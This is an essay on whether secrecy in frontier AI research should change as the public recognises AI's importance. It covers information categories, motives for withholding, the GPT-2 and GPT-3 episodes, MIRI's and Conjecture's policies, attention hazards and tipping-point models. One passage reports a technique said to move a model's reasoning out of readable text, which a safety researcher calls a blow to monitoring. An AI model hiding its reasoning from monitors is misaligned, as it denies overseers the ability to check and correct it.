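# Whether secrecy in frontier AI research should change as the public comes to see AI as important

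## What is kept secret in frontier AI research, and from whom

Frontier AI research is work on the most capable general AI systems of the day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of it. They publish some of what they learn and keep the rest secret. Some of what they withhold falls under a secrecy norm, a shared expectation (not necessarily a law) about which research information people withhold and from whom.

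In the 2010s, some researchers expected AI to become enormously consequential when most investors and governments did not. They kept certain results private partly to avoid alerting anyone who might then pour money into a race, and this worry helped create the norm of secrecy. By 2026, investors, rival developers and governments are already alert to AI's importance, which weakens this reason for secrecy.

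Whether secrecy should change depends on what a developer withholds, from whom, and why. Someone who thinks the old worry no longer applies may still see good reason to guard a model from a foreign intelligence service, but not to hide an accident from a regulator.

### The information and the audiences

In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) divided information about AI development into technical information, such as papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. Drawing on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, she noted that sharing strategic information looks beneficial, while sharing technical information may contribute to a race in the long run. She also thought papers were less dangerous to share than code, because others often struggle to rebuild a system from a paper alone.

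Understanding the disputes of 2026 requires finer categories. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that makes training or running models cheaper or better, and an engineer can memorize one and leave with it. Training progress means a developer's measurements of how well its newest models are learning. Capability levels describe what a model can do, such as whether it can break into well-protected computers unaided. An existence proof is the news that something can be done, without the method for doing it. Developers also have safety findings, incident records, and plans for what to build and when to release it.

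One announcement can belong to several of these categories. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI Models* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework and had found two previously unknown security flaws. A regulator learns the model's capability level from this, while a rival that had doubted whether anyone could build such a model gets an existence proof.

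The table sets out the main effect of telling each audience.

| Information | Rival firms | Foreign states | Regulators | Independent scientists | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Free copy of the product | Copy to run without safeguards | Direct testing | Direct testing | Open use and open misuse |
| Algorithmic insights | Cheaper training | Cheaper training | Better forecasts | Replication and criticism | Little direct use |
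| Training progress | View of a competitor's position | View of the gap to close | Early warning | Better forecasts | Sense of the pace |
| Capability levels | Mark to beat | Motive to build or steal | Grounds for rules | Checks on the claims | Informed debate, or alarm |
| Existence proofs | Reason to try | Reason to try | Early warning | Research lead | Notice of what is coming |
| Safety findings and incidents | Shared fixes | Weak points to attack | Grounds for action | Checks and repairs | Trust, or outrage |
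| Plans | Time to respond | Time to respond | Time to prepare | Time to criticise | Chance to object |

Disclosure does most of its harm when it reaches rival firms and foreign states, and most of its good when it reaches regulators and independent scientists. The public is a harder case because it includes both voters and would-be criminals, and because anything a company tells the public also reaches its rivals and foreign states.

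Transformer's May 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if a company learns its model can explain new pathways to biological weapons, this information must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately, so that they can build defences. A press release with the same content would tell an attacker which model to try before any defence existed. Telling officials carries little risk compared with telling the public, which is the reason for tiered disclosure, the practice of giving different audiences different amounts of information.

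Information still leaks from these tiers. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cited insiders who disclose milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

### Four motives for withholding

Profit is the plainest motive for secrecy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory now releasing Google's 2017 transformer paper, which introduced the design underlying today's language models.

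One reason for secrecy is the fear that criminals, terrorists or hostile states might misuse a result. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reproduces a 2019 statement in which Google gave this reason for its reviews. The company said it generally sought to share its research, but only after checking the potential for abuse.

Fear of a race, in which news of progress pushes other developers to move faster and take less care, shaped OpenAI's launch of its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Training had ended in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks. OpenAI named "acceleration risk" as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited expert forecasters to estimate how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect that risk. They predicted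 that a further six months' delay would reduce it, as would a quieter communications strategy, which draws less notice without hiding any technical fact.

A laboratory may keep research secret because it fears embarrassment, public panic or demands for regulation. Fear of embarrassment is the easiest of these motives to document. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers outright, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. Bad publicity also drives away customers, so this motive overlaps with the profit motive. Fear of panic or regulation is harder to document, because a company that acts on it has little reason to write it down.

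Outsiders rarely know whether a company keeps research secret to prevent misuse or to protect its commercial interests. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicting that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise, but also notes that companies became secretive just as their models became economically useful. Whittlestone and Ovadya had anticipated this problem and wanted established procedures for publication decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

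Public recognition of AI's importance affects some of the four motives for secrecy more than others. Public recognition here means how widely people and institutions believe that AI is, or soon will be, of great consequence. It directly affects the fear of alerting rivals and the fear of public reaction. It has much less effect on what a competitor could gain from a leaked training method or on the harm a criminal could do with a stolen model.

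### Norms, laws and security measures

Norms work through reputation and gatekeepers such as conferences. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) notes that NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, had begun to require a statement of broader impact with each paper. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the conference also rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020. The Montreal institute still found the field's publication norms fragmented and often contradictory.

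Secrecy required by law binds even people who disagree with it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, so a new design is secret without anyone having to decide to classify it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. The paper proposes a comparable system for AI, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit results to an authority that would check before publication that the work was not restricted research.

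Some government action falls between norm and law. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and notes that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The instruction restricted who could use the model but did not forbid OpenAI to publish research.

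Security measures, such as limits on who can copy model weights, are meant to prevent information theft. A developer can guard its weights closely and still publish all its safety findings. Security may also be weak at a developer that publishes nothing.

### From publishing by default to withholding

Until the late 2010s, AI researchers expected one another to publish. As evidence, Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that put its papers behind a paywall, and conferences that had started to demand code and data. In practice, they add, few laboratories released fully runnable systems or enough detail for a straightforward replication. A few researchers rejected the ideal of openness, notably those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that in 2018 made non-disclosure the default for its new results.

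The argument over secrecy spread to the whole field in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a model that generates text, and released only a smaller version. It withheld the full model for eight months, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, but others were scathing. Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

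Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues used the term to mean serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than submitting results to a government authority.

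The survey also showed each respondent three of seven aspects of research and asked how openly researchers should share them. Eighty-four per cent said researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly. The sample consisted of people who publish, and it may underweight product-focused industry researchers, so it is a better guide to the research community's ideals than to views inside companies.

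OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 roughly matched those answers. The company described the method but held back the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* dates the move away from this approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept both weights and training procedures secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave extensive test results but only a few general lines on method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for omitting the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. Customers could pay to use the model from the start, but other researchers could not learn how to build it.

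*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell. The industry papers that still appear document their work more thoroughly than earlier ones did. The study suggests this may be because the work companies still submit is essentially academic research. If so, the published literature could become more open even as companies disclose less of their frontier work.

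### Publication practice in 2026

By 2025, companies no longer reliably published the documents that usually accompany a new model. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

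Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code and made the code open source for 4. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was an interface that lets customers query a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models.

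*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall occurred because the team made several criteria stricter and scored some companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models. They tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with limited detail on method.

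Frontier AI companies advertise what their models can do but keep their training data and methods secret. This looks more like protecting profit than fear of a race, since a developer worried mainly about a race would keep quiet about its models' abilities too. Keeping data and methods secret makes it harder for rivals to catch up. That could also slow a race, so it is not clear from this pattern why a company made any particular decision.

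The laboratories still publish some of their research. In August 2026 OpenAI's research page listed new mathematical results, an automated tool for attacking its own models to find weaknesses, and a report on scientists' use of coding agents. None of these explains how to train a frontier model. In November the company went further and released measurements of its training progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that these measurements give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who praised OpenAI in a personal capacity for the amount of valuable data it had recently published.

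The hardest cases are technical details that bear on safety. In September 2026 press reports suggested that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves part of a model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal computations. Rediff reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, called it "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". OpenAI said that it remained committed to monitoring its models' written reasoning. The technique reportedly also lowers cost and improves performance, so rivals could use the same detail that outside safety researchers needed to judge the risk.

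A company can also withhold the model itself. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* asked whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion. Participants who expected internal use were also more likely to worry about the loss of outside scrutiny.

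## The early argument: do not draw attention to what AI could do

Different people defended different parts of the early case for keeping quiet about AI's potential. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Few of the organisations capable of building powerful AI believe that it is near.
2. Disclosing impressive results, or even showing strong interest in a promising method, would convince more of them.
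3. Organisations that become convinced will start building powerful AI, or speed up.
4. A more crowded race leaves developers less time for safety and makes them less willing to pay for it.
5. A cautious developer should therefore withhold such results, even when someone has already printed the facts elsewhere.

The last clause is unusual because it calls for silence about things anyone could look up, while most secrecy protects facts that other people lack. Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain how repeating a published fact could do harm.

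### Attention hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A general idea can be enough because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom adds that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

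An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to an idea, even one already published. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for the ones most likely to work, and anyone who singles out a few shortens that search. If defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. Discussion raises an idea's salience, which is how high it ranks among the things people think about and act on, as distinct from what they believe about it.

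AI laboratories have to find research directions worth funding. Researchers publish far more techniques than any laboratory can try at scale, and many lead nowhere. A rival that learns which technique a respected competitor is investing in can skip some of the others. This can be dangerous even if the rival intends no harm, because it can lead several developers to hurry towards the same goal.

Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

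### How openness could tighten a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; published in *Global Policy* in 2017), Bostrom asked whether AI developers should be more open, by which he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. He expected this to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. His main concern was the final stage before someone builds superintelligent AI.

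Bostrom considered the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever holds such systems uses them for the common good. Openness might speed up AI development and so leave less time to solve either problem, but he thought a marginal increase in openness would change the overall pace only modestly.

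He gave more weight to closer competition. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them end up near the frontier. A leader with rivals close behind cannot easily pause. If making a new system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished, a developer that stops to do it may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

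A leader in a close race also cannot adopt safety measures that reduce performance without losing its lead. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, a developer with a long lead can use the safe version for a while, but a developer with no lead would fall behind.

Bostrom used a deliberately simple model to illustrate how closed development favours large groups. In the model, building advanced AI requires $k$ key ideas, and a lone researcher finds each of them at a rate of $r$ per year. After $y$ years, the researcher has any given idea with probability $1-e^{-ry}$ and all $k$ ideas with probability $(1-e^{-ry})^k$. A closed group of $n$ researchers has any given idea with probability $1-e^{-rny}$. If $k$ is 3, $ry$ is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the group is about 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to have a given idea, but about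 290 times as likely to have all three.

When everyone publishes, the winner may need to add only one final insight to what is already public, so a group's chance of winning grows roughly in proportion to its size. Secrecy therefore leaves fewer groups able to compete. This lets the leader be more careful, but it also makes it more likely that a single developer will monopolise the benefits. Bostrom counted a lower risk of monopoly as an argument for openness.

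Bostrom judged other kinds of disclosure separately. Openness about safety methods seemed to him "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders could help with safety work, and they might correct a bias among insiders. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do, so they can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, because a developer that expects to share in the benefits even if a rival wins has less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

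Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public to prepare. But Bostrom cited a simple model, which he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which greater transparency about capabilities makes the race worse on average, even if it reveals nothing about how to design a system. This might happen because a developer that learns a rival is just behind has a new reason to cut corners.

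For science and source code, his verdict depended on timing. If advanced AI was still far off, anything a developer published would probably have spread by the final stage even without publication. A developer could then publish freely at first and stop later. But if the developer can reverse its openness at will, nobody can treat that openness as a firm promise to share the benefits of AI.

Only part of this analysis supports the argument about attention. Bostrom worried mainly that sharing technical knowledge would let competitors catch up with the leader, which could happen even if they all already believed that powerful AI was near.

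### MIRI and Conjecture

Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in its *2018 Update* why it was adopting a policy of non-disclosure. MIRI would now release most results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described the change as the most extreme reaction yet to concerns about publishing potentially dangerous work.

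MIRI was trying to find clearer concepts for thinking about how to aim powerful AI systems at chosen tasks. Soares worried that these concepts might also help people build more capable systems, and he used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster, so if MIRI's insights were like that, the institute should spread them widely. Probability theory was central to how researchers developed machine learning, even though an engineer can run an image classifier without thinking much about it. An insight like this might speed up AI in ways that took years to appear, so Soares favoured long delays before release.

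Soares's other reasons mostly concerned how MIRI's researchers worked. They had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the new policy they could share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers before telling anyone outside MIRI. Soares also thought writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of time and helped few readers. He compared MIRI's work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could skip once James Clerk Maxwell had distilled the subject into equations.

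These reasons would apply even if investors and governments already knew about AI. MIRI mostly feared that outsiders would learn something new from it, rather than notice what was already known. The policy therefore supports the argument about attention less than its date might suggest. MIRI later turned to public communication.

MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, collaborate with outsiders and show donors that the work deserved support. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to take this step, since others could learn from the consequences.

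Conjecture, a startup working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote the idea of an attention hazard into its rules. It gave staff five examples of information to presume hazardous. Three are code, techniques and theories that speed up AI training. The other two concern techniques that are already published. Staff should not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used such a technique, or is even interested in using one, because this would draw more attention to the technique.

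The company classifies its projects as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private project only with members of particular groups, such as another safety organisation. They may discuss a public project with anyone. Any employee can ask for a project to start as secret, and the person in charge of the policy has to justify a refusal. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

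Conjecture justified these restrictions with some arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 per cent. That falls to 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if it is 90 per cent. The calculation simplifies by treating each person's discretion as independent of everyone else's, but it shows why the company did not want to tell all its staff every secret.

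### The dispute over the GPT-3 paper

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper about its language model GPT-3 but let people use the model only through an interface the company controlled. The reasoning was that the model would be the hardest part for bad actors to recreate, because training it required so much computing power. This assumed that the paper contained no truly novel insight.

Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* quotes Toby Shevlane, who reported that some risk-conscious AI researchers thought "the GPT-3 paper was actually the risky thing". The paper gave many readers striking evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models trained with more data and computing power keep gaining general abilities. On this view, OpenAI had guarded the product but published the more dangerous fact, that spending more money on the same approach would work.

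Conjecture took the similar view that large language models were dangerous mainly because people now knew that such models were possible and that scaling laws held. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Because this knowledge was already public, the company favoured releasing some models, expecting that access to the weights would help safety researchers more than it would speed up AI development.

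The general point predates GPT-3. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argues that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem is solvable, rather than solving a specific engineering problem. But it also credits OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-2 with alerting the wider research community to some of the dangers, so the same news can reach both competitors and the people who might restrain them.

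To estimate how much difference GPT-3 made, Cottier first asked when experts would have expected such a model. He combined two readings of the trend in training computation with an offhand comment from one researcher, and estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The same researcher told him that other laboratories had been training ever larger models, but that it "wasn't obviously clear to everyone that scale was the main ingredient".

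His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether the speedup came from inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

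Technical details seem to have mattered less to well-resourced companies. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have finished its comparable model, OPT-175B, only two weeks sooner. The code would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group with fewer experienced engineers, two months. The comparison is rough because these are one researcher's guesses about different developers, but it fits the claim that proof that such a model could be built did more to change large companies' behaviour than missing details did to slow them.

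The episode supports the idea that disclosure can convince rivals, but it also shows that withholding a paper may not prevent this. Cottier found that excitement about GPT-3 surged when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. A company that kept its methods secret but sold access to the model would still have shown what was possible. To avoid this, it would have had to hide the model's existence and any product built on it.

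### How well the premises hold

The claim that capable organisations did not see what was coming was only partly true, even in 2020. DeepMind had already started scaling up, and EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* lists large models from several well-funded developers in the United States, China and South Korea. Some of these organisations were apparently not yet convinced that scale deserved a much larger share of their money. An attention hazard can convince an organisation of this without adding any technical knowledge, but it has less effect once a company has committed to scaling.

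In explaining its policy, Conjecture wrote that "existing actors are racing towards AGI", meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, which suggests that its rivals already knew AI was important. The company could therefore hope to avoid pointing competitors towards particular techniques, but hardly to keep them from noticing AI. Avoiding such hints matters only if competitors care what Conjecture thinks, and Google would learn more from OpenAI's interest in a technique than from a small startup's.

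Convincing people that AI matters does not always add a serious competitor. EleutherAI began in July 2020 with the goal of replicating GPT-3, a clear case of people entering the field after a disclosure. *EleutherAI* (2022) recounts that the group's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. But the group depended on donated computing power and described its models as far behind the frontier. Cottier found that getting computing power was the biggest obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. The effect on the race came mainly from companies that already had both.

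Whether close competition makes developers less careful depends on how the leader uses its lead. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, a delay that would be harder to accept with competitors close behind. A leader could instead use its lead to build the next model sooner. Bostrom observed that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-conscious, whether or not they are, so any developer can tell itself that its own secrecy makes the world safer.

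Even if all of this holds, one cautious group may prevent little harm by staying silent, particularly if it is far behind the frontier. EleutherAI defended releasing its models on these grounds, reasoning that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the damage and that well-funded actors were acquiring the technology anyway. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3* that the trend would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

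Defenders of secrecy reply that a group can disclose a secret later but cannot take back a disclosure. This favours waiting when the risk is uncertain. Nonlinear, a charity incubator, includes the point in its summary of the debate. Defenders also reply that the people who would misuse published information may not know about it. Criminals could have poisoned Tylenol capsules long before anyone did, but a spate of poisonings followed once the possibility received publicity.

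The Tylenol example fits crime better than a race between companies. Most criminals do not search the technical literature, but frontier laboratories employ people to do so. For these laboratories, the attention hazard has to come from learning which of many published ideas their competitors take seriously.

Conjecture also appealed to functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. The company summarized this as "Don't mess it up for everyone." On this view, a small group's silence matters more because it is part of a policy that many similar groups share. But this would restrain the race only if the large laboratories reasoned similarly, and OpenAI's launch of GPT-3 suggests that they did not.

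It is hard to know how often silence backfires because, as Nonlinear notes, successful suppression leaves no public record. Nobody can count the successes, while famous failures such as *Spycatcher* make suppression look hopeless.

### The damage to research groups

Strong secrecy norms can also harm the groups that adopt them, most directly by depriving them of criticism. A researcher who keeps an idea secret may never learn that it is wrong, or that someone tested it years ago. Researchers who do not intend to pursue a dangerous idea have little reason to search the literature for it. Machine learning papers also seldom report failures, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may already have failed in several projects. Researchers who do not know this can easily come to believe that dangerous discoveries are common and that they themselves are unusually good at making them.

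Secrecy can also become a source of status. Researchers who call their own idea too dangerous to share are claiming to be both brilliant and responsible, and colleagues who have not seen the idea cannot dispute either claim. Access to secret projects may then become a mark of rank. Leaders can cite secret reasons to avoid explaining a decision, and they can use secrecy to keep employees from sharing what they know about misconduct. This can happen even if everyone starts in good faith, because exaggerating a danger brings immediate rewards and nobody can check the claim.

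A small circle of trusted reviewers only partly solves these problems. The reviewers may not have time to assess every idea, and the circle cannot include a newcomer they don't know, even if that person would have made the next advance. People working to make AI more capable far outnumber safety researchers, who may fall further behind if they share less with each other than those people do.

Conjecture tried to prevent some of this. It told staff that access to a secret was not a sign of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. It also acknowledged that keeping secrets is emotionally hard, particularly at a startup where people socialize mostly with colleagues, and that a lonely or stressed employee is more likely to talk.

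MIRI reported that secrecy had helped its researchers think, which seems to contradict the criticism. Part of the difference is that MIRI's policy let its researchers talk more freely among themselves, while Conjecture also restricted what its own staff could share with one another. Both organisations gave up criticism from outsiders, and the evidence in both cases is mainly the impressions of people involved.

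Some critics within AI safety prefer a stricter rule, which would keep an idea secret only if it meets four conditions. There must be strong evidence that it substantially advances capabilities, it must work on real systems at scale, the field must not already know it, and it must offer no particular benefit to safety. This would rule out Conjecture's silence about published techniques, along with any other secrecy meant only to avoid drawing attention. It would also require cautious researchers to run the experiments they wanted to avoid, since they cannot otherwise show that an idea works at scale.

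## What public recognition is, and how it can tip

The early argument for silence relied on the premise that most organisations able to build powerful AI had not yet recognised its importance. But recognition takes several forms, and people can have one without the others. They may know what a chatbot is without expecting AI to change much, or expect AI to transform the economy but still vote based on grocery prices.

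### Four kinds of recognition

The most basic kind of recognition is awareness, or having heard of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) dates AI's rise to the top of media attention to the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2025, 48 per cent of American voters used AI at least monthly, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Awareness brings AI companies customers and recruits, but does little by itself to start a race.

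The belief that AI matters affects the race to develop it most when investors and governments hold that belief. Investors pay for the computing power that frontier models need, and they will pay more if they expect AI to be enormously profitable. A government that expects AI to shift the balance of power may subsidise developers, regulate them or try to take them over. Voters who believe AI matters influence the race only through the governments they elect.

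Believing that a particular route to powerful AI works is a further step. The scaling hypothesis is one such belief. A president can be sure that AI will transform warfare without having any view on whether larger language models are the way to build it. A rival laboratory and its investors need such a view because they have to decide where to spend their money. An attention hazard mostly concerns this belief. Pollsters seldom ask about it, and a voter's opinion of scaling laws would make little difference.

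Salience matters most among voters and the politicians who answer to them. Voters who consider AI dangerous put little pressure on a government if they choose candidates for other reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low, and they expect this to favour the technology industry, which has money and lobbyists.

Laboratories can recognize AI's importance years before the public does. More than two years before ChatGPT made AI a popular topic, GPT-3 helped convince large laboratories that scaling worked.

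### The threshold model

A tipping point is the level of support beyond which a belief or behaviour spreads through a group by itself. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how this can happen in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His model covers choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others join. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will.

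Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. This raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

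The general rule is short. Let $F(x)$ be the proportion of the crowd with a threshold of $x$ or lower, and let $r(t)$ be the proportion rioting at time $t$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a level at which $F(r) = r$.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

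The model gives some support to the early case for secrecy. If several laboratories would each bet heavily on large language models once enough others had, one impressive publication might set off a series of these bets, so one developer's decision not to publish might hold them all back.

However, this depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes act too early or too late. A person's chance of joining rises smoothly with participation and is one half at the threshold. People can also drop out after joining. With an average error rate of about 3 per cent, most of the fragility in Granovetter's example disappeared, because someone would eventually join early and close the gap. A little randomness could even start a cascade in a group that had too few instigators, and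 these effects were much stronger in larger groups.

If recognition spreads in this way, one developer's silence is more likely to delay it than prevent it. The delay could be longer when only a few laboratories are involved, since fewer people can act early. Both papers describe mathematical models, though, and neither measured the thresholds of real investors or laboratories.

### An experimental tipping point

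*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that looked for tipping points among real people. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for the face at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and did not know how large the group was.

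Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a different name whatever their partners did. They ran five trials, each comparing a group that was less than 25 per cent confederates with one that was at least 25 per cent confederates.

In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round. When confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of a group, 72 to 100 per cent of the ordinary participants adopted it. A minority of 31 per cent won over everyone. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent, and in one trial a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

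This is good evidence that tipping points can occur when people want to coordinate, but much weaker evidence about national politics. The participants had no reason to care which name the group used, whereas voters have interests, party loyalties and beliefs about what is true. The participants also lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner, while voters face no such penalty for ranking AI below healthcare. Everyone in the experiment was equally likely to meet everyone else, and there were no newspapers, lobbyists or party leaders to influence many people at once.

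Centola and colleagues caution that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model, the required minority grows when people remember more of their past interactions, and grows slightly when they are biased towards the existing convention. They also note that people's emotional commitments can add resistance, which their experiment did not test.

They thought the results might apply better to organisations, which have clear boundaries and reward members for coordinating with their peers. A secrecy norm among AI researchers is closer to that case than an election is. Researchers may lose their colleagues' trust if they publish when those colleagues withhold, and may lose recognition and job offers if they withhold when everyone else publishes.

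### Common knowledge

Thresholds depend on what people can see others doing, so it matters whether a belief is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Many people can privately hold the same belief without it being common knowledge.

Suppose ten employees of an AI company all think it should slow down, but each will say so only if sure that five colleagues will too. In an anonymous survey, all ten would support slowing down, yet they might stay silent in the office for years. If a manager then reads out the result at a staff meeting, all ten learn that their colleagues agree with them, and that everyone else in the room has learned it too, even though nobody's opinion of the company's pace has changed.

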